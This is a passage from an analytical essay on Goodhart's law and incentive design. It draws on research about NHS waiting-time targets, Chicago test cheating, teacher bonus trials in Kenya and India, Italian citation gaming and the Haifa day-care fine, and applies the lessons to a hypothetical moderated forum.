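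How to interpret this contrast depends on Californian law. Sanga thinks the courts would probably refuse to enforce severance pay that was conditional on a void promise, which would leave the payments to the employer's discretion. If the courts would instead ignore the condition and order payment, the employer has no discretion and the contracts don't support the theory. Sanga also studied only what companies wrote, so we don't know whether executives stayed away from rivals. The example is also awkward for supporters of discretion, because the employers were using discretion to obtain something the state had barred them from demanding. Forum moderators could similarly use trusted status to discourage members from criticizing them, even when the rules allow it.

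Vagueness can help both sides of an agreement. In *Effects of Contract Ambiguity in Interorganizational Governance*, Zheng, Griffith and colleagues (2020) conclude from three studies of franchising that ambiguity about a party's obligations can encourage joint problem solving and deter lawsuits. They studied ambiguity about the franchisor's obligations. Fewer lawsuits are good if the two firms are settling problems by discussion, but a franchisee may also not sue because it can't tell what the franchisor promised.

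An exact contract term can do harm when one side enforces it to the letter. The economist Benjamin Klein described such a case in a 1996 article that Bolton (2019) reprints in part in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*. In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy all its closed metal car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Fisher needed this protection because it had to invest in machinery useful only for General Motors' cars. The price was Fisher's variable costs, such as wages and transport, plus 17.6 per cent.

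When demand for cars rose, Fisher used more labour instead of buying machines and put its plants far from General Motors' assembly plant. Fisher received an extra $17.60 for every unnecessary $100 of wages but had to pay for machines itself. General Motors eventually bought the company. Klein thinks both firms knew that the formula created bad incentives but expected a more complete contract to cost them more. He concludes that people leave things unwritten partly because a court may enforce an imperfect term against its purpose, though he also says court enforcement is the obvious benefit of writing terms down.

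### When a better count weakens trust

Discretion over rewards works only if people trust whoever has it. An employer can promise a bonus for cooperation and then save money by claiming that the worker was uncooperative, and no court can check the claim. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyses what happens to such promises when the employer can also base pay on a count.

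People who favor combining measured rules with discretion accept that a measured rule alone can go badly wrong. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they delivered steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying in advance for services. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, combines a measured rule with managers' judgment. Baker and colleagues report that it pays workers by the piece, but that in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus based on managers' views of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. The company has done very well, but one example can't show how much of that success comes from the combination.

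In their model, a worker either makes a valuable contribution in a given period or doesn't. The firm and the worker can both see which, but neither can prove it in court. A court can verify a separate count, but on some days the count is too easy to raise and on others too hard. The variance of this mismatch, *v*, measures how distorted the count is. The firm offers an enforceable bonus *β* on the count and a second bonus *b* for the contribution itself, which the worker receives only if the firm keeps its word.

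If *b* could safely equal the full value of the contribution, which is 1, the firm wouldn't need the count. For any smaller *b*, the best bonus on the count is

*β* = (1 − *b*) / (1 + *v*).

The count thus makes up part of the incentive that the promise leaves out, and it makes up less if it is more distorted. To know how large a promise workers can believe, one has to compare the firm's profits after keeping its word and after breaking it. If the firm breaks its word, workers never trust its judgment again, but they will still work for a bonus on the count if the pay is good enough. The promise is believable when

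*V* − *V*₀ ≥ *rb*,

where *V* is the profit per period if the firm keeps its word, *V*₀ is the profit per period if it has lost the workers' trust, and *r* is the interest rate per period. A more accurate count raises *V*, but it may raise *V*₀ by more.

The figures below are calculated from their equations, using the settings from one of their illustrations, including an 8 per cent interest rate. The count becomes more accurate from top to bottom.

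| Distortion of the count (*v*) | Bonus by judgment (*b*) | Bonus on the count (*β*) | Profit, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 0.69 | None | 88% |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 0 (perfect) | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

A poor count helps a little, even though the firm couldn't make a profit from it alone. It makes the relationship with workers more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word and can promise a larger bonus. Once the count improves enough that *v* falls below about 3.2, the firm could make a profit from the count alone. Losing the workers' trust then costs it less, so workers believe only smaller promises. Below about 0.9 they believe none, and profit is at its lowest, about 37 per cent of the best possible. Profit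 recovers only as the count becomes nearly perfect.

In this example, a moderately good count does more harm than no count, even if nobody games it in a new way. The harm comes from having an alternative that people can tolerate even without trust. This problem is different from Goodhart's law, and improving the measure can make it worse.

The model fits a forum only loosely. A moderator saves no money by denying a member trusted status, and few forum members would bother to punish a broken promise forever, as workers in the model do. But a forum whose program keeps order reasonably well could manage without its members' confidence, so it might put less effort into fair explanations and appeals. A group that adds a count to support its moderators' judgment should therefore check a year later whether people still trust that judgment.

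### Making a count harder to game

After a group has decided what to count and how much should depend on the count, it can still make the count harder to exploit. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes several ways to do this. It explains how they should work and where they might fail, but doesn't report experiments comparing groups that use them with groups that don't.

One approach is to measure more things. If a school measures only reading and arithmetic, Manheim thinks adding even a rough measure of science and art would reduce the pressure to neglect them. The forum could ask both sides of a dispute whether the moderator treated them fairly. Their ratings would be a poor measure of how well the dispute was settled, but they would give the moderator a reason to spend time on disputes. Additional measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way, as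 when students cheat on every test. Having more measures also makes it harder to know what to concentrate on.

Manheim also considers keeping a measure secret, which Garrabrant suggested as a partial defence, but recommends it only when people understand the goal, since otherwise they don't know what to do. In an exam, for example, students know the subject but not the questions. People can also work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best for a measure that a group uses once and then replaces. Secrecy also favours anyone who learns the measure from a friend, and members can't challenge a decision if they don't know its basis.

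The forum could reduce these objections by publishing its rule and keeping only the checks secret. Suppose moderators have time to read one of the forum's four sections each week. Writing a fair restatement takes 2 units of effort, and the penalty for pasting one is equivalent to 12 units. If nobody knows which section the moderators will read, the expected penalty for pasting is 12/4 = 3, which is more than the effort of writing, so members have a reason to write fair restatements in every section. If the moderators announce the section, members have a reason to write them only there.

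Now suppose that a fair restatement takes effort equivalent to a penalty of 5. The expected penalty of 3 is no longer enough to make anyone comply, while an announced check still produces fair restatements in one section out of four. Secret checks are therefore better when the effort of complying is small compared with the expected penalty, and announced checks are better otherwise. Under secret checks, two members who paste the same sentence may also be treated differently, though each faced the same risk when pasting it.

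A group can also leave the reward itself to chance. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks. The worker knows which task is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the worker knows the reward for each task in advance, they concentrate on the easier one. A worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will earn more has reason to do some of both.

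Suppose an hour on reports earns the moderator 1.2 points and an hour on disputes earns 1. If the forum awards half of these points for each task, the moderator spends all 10 hours on reports and earns 6. If it instead tosses a coin at the end of the week and awards full points for only one task, a moderator who did only reports would earn either 12 points or none. Suppose also that the moderator's satisfaction is the square root of the points, so each additional point matters less. The best choice is then about 5.5 hours on reports and 4.5 on disputes, which earns about 6.5 or 4.5 points depending on the coin. The community's benefit rises from 0 to almost 5.

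A moderator who cared only about the average would still spend all 10 hours on reports, because the average would still be 6. The device therefore relies on people disliking the risk it creates. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which more balanced effort is worth that risk. Those conditions would be hard to explain to a moderator who had worked well all week and lost points on a coin toss, and Manheim expects random rewards to seem unfair.

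After-the-fact specification means choosing the measure once people have acted. Evaluators can then see which figures people have inflated and ignore them. Manheim acknowledges that this delays feedback and makes it easy for evaluators to justify the decision they already wanted. He suggests either publishing a list of measures beforehand and letting evaluators only drop or reweight some of them, or having an uninvolved third party choose the measures.

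Baker and colleagues reach a similar compromise in a second model. The firm tells workers how it will measure their work but decides part of the reward afterwards, when it can judge how misleading the figures are. Because the firm will be tempted to judge too harshly, it does better to fix part of the reward in advance. The forum could pay half the bonus for every closed report and the other half after someone reads a sample of them. This would limit both what the moderator could gain from careless work and what the forum could take away unfairly.

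Some groups add a clause that forbids gaming the rule, as Wikipedia does for its three-revert rule. On the forum, the clause might let moderators treat a pasted restatement as an empty box. Members would keep an exact rule for ordinary cases, and moderators could deal with new tricks without rewriting the rule. But members who stayed within the limit could still be penalized, and people would argue about one another's intentions, which the count was supposed to prevent. A narrower clause, such as one that covers only text copied from the other person's post, would leave less to argue about but miss other tricks.

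A clause like this lets moderators punish members who comply with the rules. The forum could separately let them excuse members who break the rules, as Aristotle would have recommended for the correction about the bus. The two powers need different safeguards. A member who is punished has a reason to appeal, but when a moderator quietly excuses a friend, nobody involved has a reason to complain. Publishing these exemptions would let other members compare them.

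Moderators can also use the count to decide which cases to read. Suppose members write 2,000 disagreeing replies a month, of which 50 have empty boxes, and judging a reply takes 5 minutes. Reading all of them would take about 167 hours, but reading the 50 would take about 4. This would spare harmless corrections but miss pasted restatements, because those boxes aren't empty. The moderators could also read a random 40 of the filled boxes, which would take a little over 3 hours. If 10 per cent of filled boxes contain pasted text, a sample of 40 would include about four of them on average, with only about a 1.5 per cent chance of including none.

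Rewarding people for reaching a set level instead of for the highest score makes extremal failures less likely, but Manheim points out that a limit can itself become a target. After regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and he thinks some crews may now be more overworked than before. The forum would have the same problem if it told moderators to spend at most 30 minutes on a dispute and they began to treat 30 minutes as normal.

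### Giving people the means to improve

These devices all make gaming less rewarding or easier to catch. A group can also respond to Goodhart's law by making honest improvement easier, on the view that people distort figures mainly when someone demands a better result that they have no means of producing.

Suppose a fair restatement on the forum takes a member 4 minutes and saves them 2 minutes of later quarrelling, while pasting takes a few seconds and saves nothing. Restating takes 2 minutes more than it saves, so the member pastes. If the forum keeps the same penalty but shows members some good restatements, and they learn to write one in a minute, restating saves them a minute more than it takes and they have no reason to paste.

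The forum could make this more likely by using its count for diagnosis. Manheim suggests that an employer who now uses performance figures to award bonuses could use them to find out who is excelling and who is falling behind, and ask the first group to mentor the second. Similarly, the forum could offer help to members with many empty boxes instead of locking their accounts. But people don't always use diagnostic figures only for diagnosis. Manheim mentions a British reading check that experts designed to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but that was then used to grade teachers and schools.

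Some people game a measure even when they are able to do the work properly. The retailer Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and Baker and colleagues describe how mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary ones. The mechanics presumably knew how to repair cars honestly, so training would have done little to stop them while unnecessary repairs paid as well as necessary ones. Similarly, teaching members to restate others' views will help those who find it difficult, but not a member who enjoys writing caricatures.

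### Deciding in advance when to revise

Even a well-designed count may stop working as people get used to it. Manheim recommends trying to game a measure before adopting it, then setting a date to review it and listing events that would trigger an earlier review. The forum's moderators could spend an evening trying to fill the box without reading the other person's post, and would probably discover that pasting works before any member did. But each condition added to close a loophole in advance also restricts people who were using their freedom well. In Manheim's example, a school counts teachers' classroom hours, then requires specific amounts of preparation and consultation so that teachers don't neglect either. These requirements prevent teachers from choosing what would help their own classes most.

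A reader replying to the article *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* on the business site Commoncog argues that every metric eventually stops being useful for decisions. It may improve until it levels off, fail to move because nobody can influence it, or get worse because something else outweighs people's efforts. The reader recommends reviewing metrics regularly and replacing those that no longer help.

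Retiring a measure that has levelled off makes sense when a group uses it to choose its next project, but less so when the group uses it to enforce a rule. If reports of members posting one another's addresses fall to zero and stay there, the moderators learn nothing new from the count, but the ban may be what keeps it there. Before retiring such a measure, the forum could suspend it in one section for a month and see whether behaviour there changes.

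Frequent revision makes a measurable rule less predictable and means it takes more work to write. A fixed review date, with changes announced a month ahead, lets members rely on the current rule until then. But anyone who has found a loophole can also keep using it until then, so the moderators would need a way to act sooner when the abuse is serious.

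## What numerical targets did in hospitals, schools and science

The planning forum can count restatements, but it has no second measure of understanding to check the count against. Hospitals and schools often have a second measure, such as death records, patient surveys about waiting times, or pupils' scores on tests that carry no reward for their teachers. Researchers have used these measures to estimate how much of a reported improvement was real and what happened to the work that nobody counted.

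### Waiting for an operation in England

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients in Britain free of charge, and for decades many of them waited a year or more for a planned operation. In 2000 the government told English hospitals that by March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for admission. It then lowered the limit in steps, to six months by the end of 2005. It also published a rating of zero to three stars for each trust (an organization that runs hospitals or other services). Managers of trusts with bad results could lose their jobs.

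Reported figures improved quickly under England's star ratings. According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), almost nobody on the English waiting list in March 2003 had been waiting more than 12 months. The share was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 per cent before the ratings. In the first year the target counted towards their stars, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

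Some of the reported improvement was false, and some of the methods used to meet targets hurt people. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The records of one such service showed a spike in responses at eight minutes and a sharp drop just after. Services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classed that way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within the time limit. Others met a limit on waiting for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

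Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organizations gamed their targets, from 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they cite. These percentages count organizations, so they don't measure how much of the improvement was false. A service that altered a few dozen records counts the same as one that altered thousands. Much of the data came from the organizations being rated, but nobody audited the figures systematically, and most of the gaming was discovered by accident. Bevan and Hood accept that they can't say how much of the improvement was genuine.

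Patient surveys give a rough check on the reported improvement in emergency departments, which were supposed to deal with patients within four hours. Official figures put the share of patients who left in time at 77 per cent in 2002 and 96 per cent in 2004–05, a rise of 19 percentage points. In the surveys, the share rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05, a rise of 8 points, or a little under half of the official gain. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first survey probably came after some of it had happened. Patients may also misjudge how long they waited. Still, the surveys suggest that the reported improvement was partly real and partly invented.

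### England compared with Scotland

Scotland offers a better test because its health policy was much the same as England's until 1999, when the UK government handed control of health services to new administrations. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee but didn't publish hospitals' results or threaten their managers. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that the English policy cut the share of people on the waiting list who had waited over six months by about 20 per cent, and the share who had waited 12 months or more by nearly 60 per cent.

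They point out that the shorter waits came from monitoring the target closely and punishing failure. Scotland also had a precise limit but didn't enforce it, so the comparison separates the effect of penalties from the effect of precision.

In a later paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) examined how long admitted patients had waited and whether other care had suffered. They estimated that the policy cut the average wait by 13 days, from roughly 94 days before it began. The longest waits fell most, with a reduction of 55 days at the 90th percentile (the wait that nine in ten patients don't exceed). The shortest waits rose by about a day.

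The estimates imply that the average wait rose by about 8 days in Scotland between the two periods and fell by 4 or 5 days in England. About two-thirds of the 13-day benefit is therefore an increase that England is presumed to have avoided. The presumption is reasonable because average waits had followed similar trends in the two countries before the policy, and waits also worsened in Wales and Northern Ireland. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison with Wales, and an earlier version of that work also found that the targets reduced waits. But if Scotland's health service had troubles of its own that lengthened waits after 1999, the benefit was smaller than 13 days.

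Propper and colleagues also looked for the damage that critics had predicted, and found no sign that hospitals had discharged patients early or neglected emergencies. Length of stay and the number of emergency admissions didn't change relative to Scotland. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7 per cent. That fall shouldn't be credited to the target, since English hospitals under more pressure from it had about the same death rates as those under less.

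Propper and colleagues did find evidence of manipulation. The target covered only patients on an "active" list, so a hospital could improve its figures by suspending patients, which moved them temporarily to another list, or by removing them altogether. They measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its patients who would break the limit within three months unless treated. They then compared a hospital at the 90th percentile of this measure with one at the 10th.

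| Effect of high rather than low pressure, per hospital per quarter | Patients |
|---|---|
| Additional admissions | 400 |
| Additional removals from the list | 180 |
| Additional suspensions | 70 |

Of the evidence in the hospital studies, these figures come closest to a direct comparison of gain and distortion. Even if every additional removal and suspension was a trick, admissions accounted for 400 of the 650 patients who came off the active list, or about 62 per cent. Some removals were surely legitimate, because lists include people who have died or been treated elsewhere. Suspensions also couldn't have produced the 13-day reduction, because Propper and colleagues calculated it from the dates of the decision to admit and the admission.

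Removal is more worrying, because a patient whom a hospital wrongly took off the list and never treated disappears from the waiting times and from most of the quality measures, which cover only people admitted to hospital. Propper and colleagues acknowledge this. Death rates also wouldn't have shown the harm to the eye patients who went blind. The study is good evidence that the target didn't make hospital care worse on average, but it can't rule out serious harm to a small number of people whom these measures missed.

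### Four hours in the emergency department

Researchers disagree more openly about the four-hour target. Bevan and Hood listed several ways hospitals had gamed it, including drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations while officials were measuring. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* used data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006, and found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

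Both can be right, because an inspector can find an abuse at a few hospitals that is too rare to show up in national data. Every trust in Kelman and Friedman's data was also subject to the target, so they had no English hospitals without it for comparison.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimated the effect of the four-hour target without a comparison group. Emergency departments discharged or admitted an unusually large number of patients just before 240 minutes. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the departure times of patients who left well before or well after that point to estimate what the pattern would have been without the target. The target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes, or about 7 minutes averaged over all patients.

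To find out how the target affected treatment, the researchers had to separate changes in doctors' decisions from changes in the mix of patients. The patients who left just before four hours included some who would otherwise have stayed longer, and these tended to be sicker. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who leave in the last hour before the limit, 80 would have left then even without the target, and doctors would have admitted 30 per cent of them to a ward. The other 20 would have stayed past four hours, and doctors would have admitted 60 per cent of them. The change in the mix alone would produce 24 + 12 = 36 admissions. If the hospital admits 41, the target has changed the decision for five patients.

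The target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent. Hospitals gave these patients little additional treatment on the ward, so they seem to have admitted many of them to meet the time limit, which is the kind of gaming that critics of targets describe. The extra admissions also raised the cost of care over the following month by about 5 per cent. But deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent.

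Faster care seems a more likely cause of the fall in deaths than the additional admissions. Patients with the most serious diagnoses had the largest reductions in waiting and in deaths, although the target didn't raise their chance of admission any more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer additional admissions, but deaths fell by about as much. Deaths from strokes and lung disease fell, while deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay in an emergency department would hardly affect, did not. The spike at four hours could come from hurried work or from false records, but false records wouldn't have reduced deaths, so at least part of the spike must reflect real changes in care.

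The method assumes that the target had no effect on patients who left within three hours. If staff neglected some of them to treat others who were about to pass the limit, the estimate would leave out the effect of that neglect. Gruber and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none outside the last hour. They couldn't observe what happened to people who called for an ambulance while ambulances were queuing outside a hospital.

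A study of more than five million English patients also linked delay to death. It found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. When NHS England planned to abolish the four-hour target, *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) used these results to argue for keeping it. The results show that long delays are dangerous, but not that a four-hour target is the best way to prevent them.

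Results abroad are less clear. Australia introduced its own four-hour limits from 2009, and a study of 16 hospitals found less overcrowding but was inconclusive on whether fewer patients died, according to Open Forum, an Australian policy site. In New Zealand, researchers found that at least four health districts had gamed a six-hour target, sometimes by stopping the clock before patients had left. The evidence for a reduction in deaths is therefore strong, but it comes from England.

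### Test scores in Chicago

Performance is harder to measure in schools than in hospitals. A patient who waits three months instead of nine is clearly better off, but a pupil with a higher test score may not know more.

In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils with very low scores. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched the city's test records for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where several pupils gave the same improbable run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that it became more common when more depended on the results.

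In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt check their method by having officials retest selected classrooms under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they had suspected of cheating, but held up in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers. The method could therefore tell good teaching from cheating, which the published scores could not do.

Cheating on this scale ruins the results of the affected classrooms but barely changes the city's average. If it added a full year's progress to the scores of 5 per cent of classrooms, the average would rise by a twentieth of a year. The 4 to 5 per cent figure is also a minimum, because it excludes cheating too subtle to leave a pattern. It also excludes legal ways to raise scores without teaching much, such as drilling pupils on the test's format.

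Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied one of the legal ways in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). Chicago's rules, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act that followed, judged schools by how many pupils passed a fixed mark. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took the test after each reform with similar pupils who had taken it before. Scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils didn't gain in reading or mathematics, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

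A teacher with ten spare hours might have one pupil who is 2 points short of the pass mark and needs four hours of help, and another who is 20 points short and needs sixty. A target based on the number of passes gives the teacher a reason to help the first pupil but not the second, who would fail even with all ten hours. This can happen without cheating, and the gains in the middle were probably real, but the pass mark changed which pupils received the teaching. Rewarding every pupil's progress equally would remove the reason to concentrate on those near the pass mark, although it would still favour pupils whose scores are easiest to raise.

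### Bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India

Two randomized trials of paying teachers for test scores reached nearly opposite conclusions. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer's *Teacher Incentives* (2010) studied 100 primary schools in Kenya. Teachers at half of them could win prizes worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. Pupils who missed the exam counted against the school, so teachers couldn't gain by keeping weak pupils at home.

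More pupils sat the exams, and scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on those that carried no reward. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. This suggests that pupils learned how to take a particular test.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, 2011) compared 200 schools where teachers could earn bonuses with 100 where they couldn't, all in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The bonuses depended on pupils' average improvement in mathematics and language, and came to about 3 per cent of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the exact middle past about 11 in every 100 pupils.

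Science and social studies carried no bonus, but scores in both were also higher in the bonus schools. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model can account for this if work on one task makes another easier, for example if children who read better also learn more science. Scores also rose on test questions that pupils couldn't answer from memorized examples.

The rewards were similar in size, so size probably doesn't explain the contrast. The Kenyan prizes came to between 2 and 4 per cent of a year's pay, and many teachers won nothing. Kenyan schools competed for the prizes, so a teacher couldn't know whether more effort would win one, whereas Indian teachers earned more for each point of improvement beyond a minimum. The Indian tests may also have been harder to coach for. To measure results that weren't rewarded, the Kenyan trial used other exams in school subjects, while the Indian trial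 used subjects that carried no bonus. Any of these differences could explain the results, and so could differences between the two school systems.

### When Italy counted citations

Scientists have long judged one another's work by reading it and arguing about it. Citations, which credit the earlier work a paper draws on, were a by-product of that process. They were a fair sign of influence as long as few careers depended on them.

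Under a law passed in 2010, Italian academics must qualify nationally before a university can make them professors. In the first rounds, which began in 2012, candidates in most sciences had to exceed published thresholds on at least two of three measures: number of articles, number of citations, and *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. These measures included candidates' citations of their own work. A researcher with ten papers cited at least 11 times each, and an eleventh cited ten times, could raise their *h*-index from 10 to 11 by citing the eleventh once in their next article.

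In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019), Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich tracked the share of citations to a country's papers that came from that same country, for Italy and other large research nations from 2000 to 2016. Italy's share rose noticeably after the reform, and they suggested that researchers were citing themselves and trading citations with colleagues.

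The measure is open to dispute because it counts citations between different Italian researchers, most of which are innocent, as well as true self-citations. It can also change if a country publishes more, which creates more domestic work to cite, or if its researchers write more papers with foreigners, since a joint paper counts for both countries. A rise that begins at the time of a reform suggests a link, but a national total can't show who changed their behaviour.

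Marco Seeber and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Self-citation rose strongly among those with the most to gain, namely assistant and associate professors and people with relatively few citations. Growth in Italian research or foreign collaboration wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Younger researchers may still have had other reasons to cite themselves more, such as writing a series of connected papers, so the study is evidence of gaming but doesn't prove it in any one case.

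Neither study measured whether Italian research got better or worse. The thresholds may have stopped some committees from promoting weak candidates with powerful friends, the sort of favouritism that worries supporters of measurable rules. The studies estimate the distortion but not any benefit, so they don't prove that the reform failed.

Research funders and universities have meanwhile moved away from such counts. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions not to judge researchers by the journals they publish in. In 2020 China's ministries told universities to stop paying cash for papers and to rely less on citation indexes. A European agreement of 2022 commits its signatories to base assessment mainly on expert judgment, supported by numbers. It gives them five years to complete a round of reform, so the earliest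 deadlines fall in 2027. It is too soon to compare the results, and a return to judgment could bring back the problems that made counting attractive.

### Why some targets did better than others

Four differences between these cases could plausibly explain the results.

| Case | Closeness of count to goal | Easy ways to manipulate it | Stakes | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English waits for operations | Close | Suspend or remove patients | Managers' jobs | Occasional spot checks |
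| English four-hour target | Fairly close | Admit patients to stop the clock, alter times | Managers' jobs | Occasional inspections |
| Chicago tests | Partial | Change answers, drill for the test | Probation for schools | Little before the retests |
| Kenyan prizes | Partial | Coach for the exam | Up to 43% of a month's pay | Exams run from outside the school |
| Indian bonuses | Partial | Coach for the test | About 3% of a year's pay | Tests run from outside the school |
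| Italian thresholds | Distant | Cite oneself or friends | Eligibility for promotion | Committees read the work, but the counts included self-citations |

Only the effect of stakes has been tested much. England enforced its waiting limits and Scotland didn't, and the comparison shows that higher stakes shortened waits. Within England, hospitals under more pressure admitted more patients and also removed more from the list without admitting them. Cheating in Chicago and self-citation in Italy both increased where people had more to gain. Raising the stakes seems to increase both honest effort and gaming, which is roughly what Frankel and Kartik's model would predict if some of the effort were useful. Low stakes aren't necessarily safe, because the small prizes in Kenya still produced mostly coaching.

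The most attractive explanation for the difference between hospitals and citations is that waiting times are closer to the real goal than citation counts are. Patients want to wait less, so a hospital that really shortens waits does some good even if its managers care only about star ratings, whereas a citation in itself benefits nobody. This is conjecture, because no researcher has given similar organizations a closer and a more distant measure of the same goal and compared the results, and the cases in the table differ in almost every other way too. If it is right, it is bad news for the planning forum, because a count of restatements is more like a citation count than a waiting time.

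The evidence that checking reduces gaming is also thin. Levitt reported in *Freakonomics*, his 2005 book with Stephen Dubner, that cheating in Chicago fell by more than 30 per cent in the year after the city investigated and dismissed some teachers. The fall is consistent with audits deterring gaming, but there was no comparison city. Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of performance data and some randomness in when and how inspectors check, as plausible remedies that they did not test.

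A trial could settle much of this. Officials would randomly assign schools to one of four groups, with a high or low reward for test scores and with or without surprise retests. All the pupils would then sit a second, unrewarded test whose content teachers didn't know in advance. The rise in scores on the second test would measure the gain, and any additional rise on the rewarded test would measure the distortion. Researchers should also follow pupils who left the school or missed the exam, since the worst harm in the English hospitals fell on people the targets didn't count.

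Such a trial would need about 540 schools in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that retests change learning by 0.1 standard deviations. This assumes that 15 per cent of the variation in scores lies between schools and that 40 pupils take the test in each. Detecting that retests have an effect 0.1 standard deviations larger when rewards are high would take about four times as many schools, or more than 2,000. A good test of pupils' earlier attainment would reduce both numbers, but the second would probably still exceed the 300 schools that Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared.

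## Whether explicit rules and scores change why people comply

Targets in hospitals and schools did harm mostly because people found ways around them or neglected work the targets didn't cover. A rule might also do harm among people who would do neither, by weakening their own reasons for behaving well. Economists call this effect crowding out, and payments and penalties can cause it too. For example, a forum member who used to restate opponents' views out of consideration might start doing it only to keep their account open, and stop in any thread the program doesn't check.

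### A fine for collecting children late

The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. Parents' contracts gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded how many parents came late. Six randomly chosen centres then posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes after closing. Parents paid it with their monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. After 12 weeks, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The other four centres never introduced a fine.

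| Period | Late arrivals per week, average of six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, average of four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

While the fine applied, lateness rose by at least 70 per cent in every centre that had the fine and hardly changed in the others. If the fine had no effect, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that the six centres randomly chosen for it would also have the largest increases. The study was small, though, and the researchers dropped two of the original 12 centres, whose records were incomplete. Most parents also still arrived on time. In the six centres, the share of pickups that were late rose from roughly 5 per cent before the fine to 11 per cent at the end.

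### Why the fine might have backfired

The explanation in the paper's title, "A Fine Is a Price," is that parents had seen the teacher's wait as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, but once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. It was also cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. But this doesn't explain why they kept coming late after the fine ended, when the wait was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add an assumption to explain that, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

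Their other explanation is that the fine gave parents information about the manager, which doesn't require any change in what parents cared about. Before the fine, parents didn't know what a manager would do about repeated lateness. A strict manager might expel the child, while a mild one could do no more than charge a small sum, so parents were careful not to be late too often. They learned from the fine that their manager was mild. Parents for whom being late was worth more than 10 shekels now had reason to do it more often, and cancelling the fine didn't make the manager seem any stricter. This explanation also fits the gradual rise, because parents would have tested the centre's reaction a little at a time.

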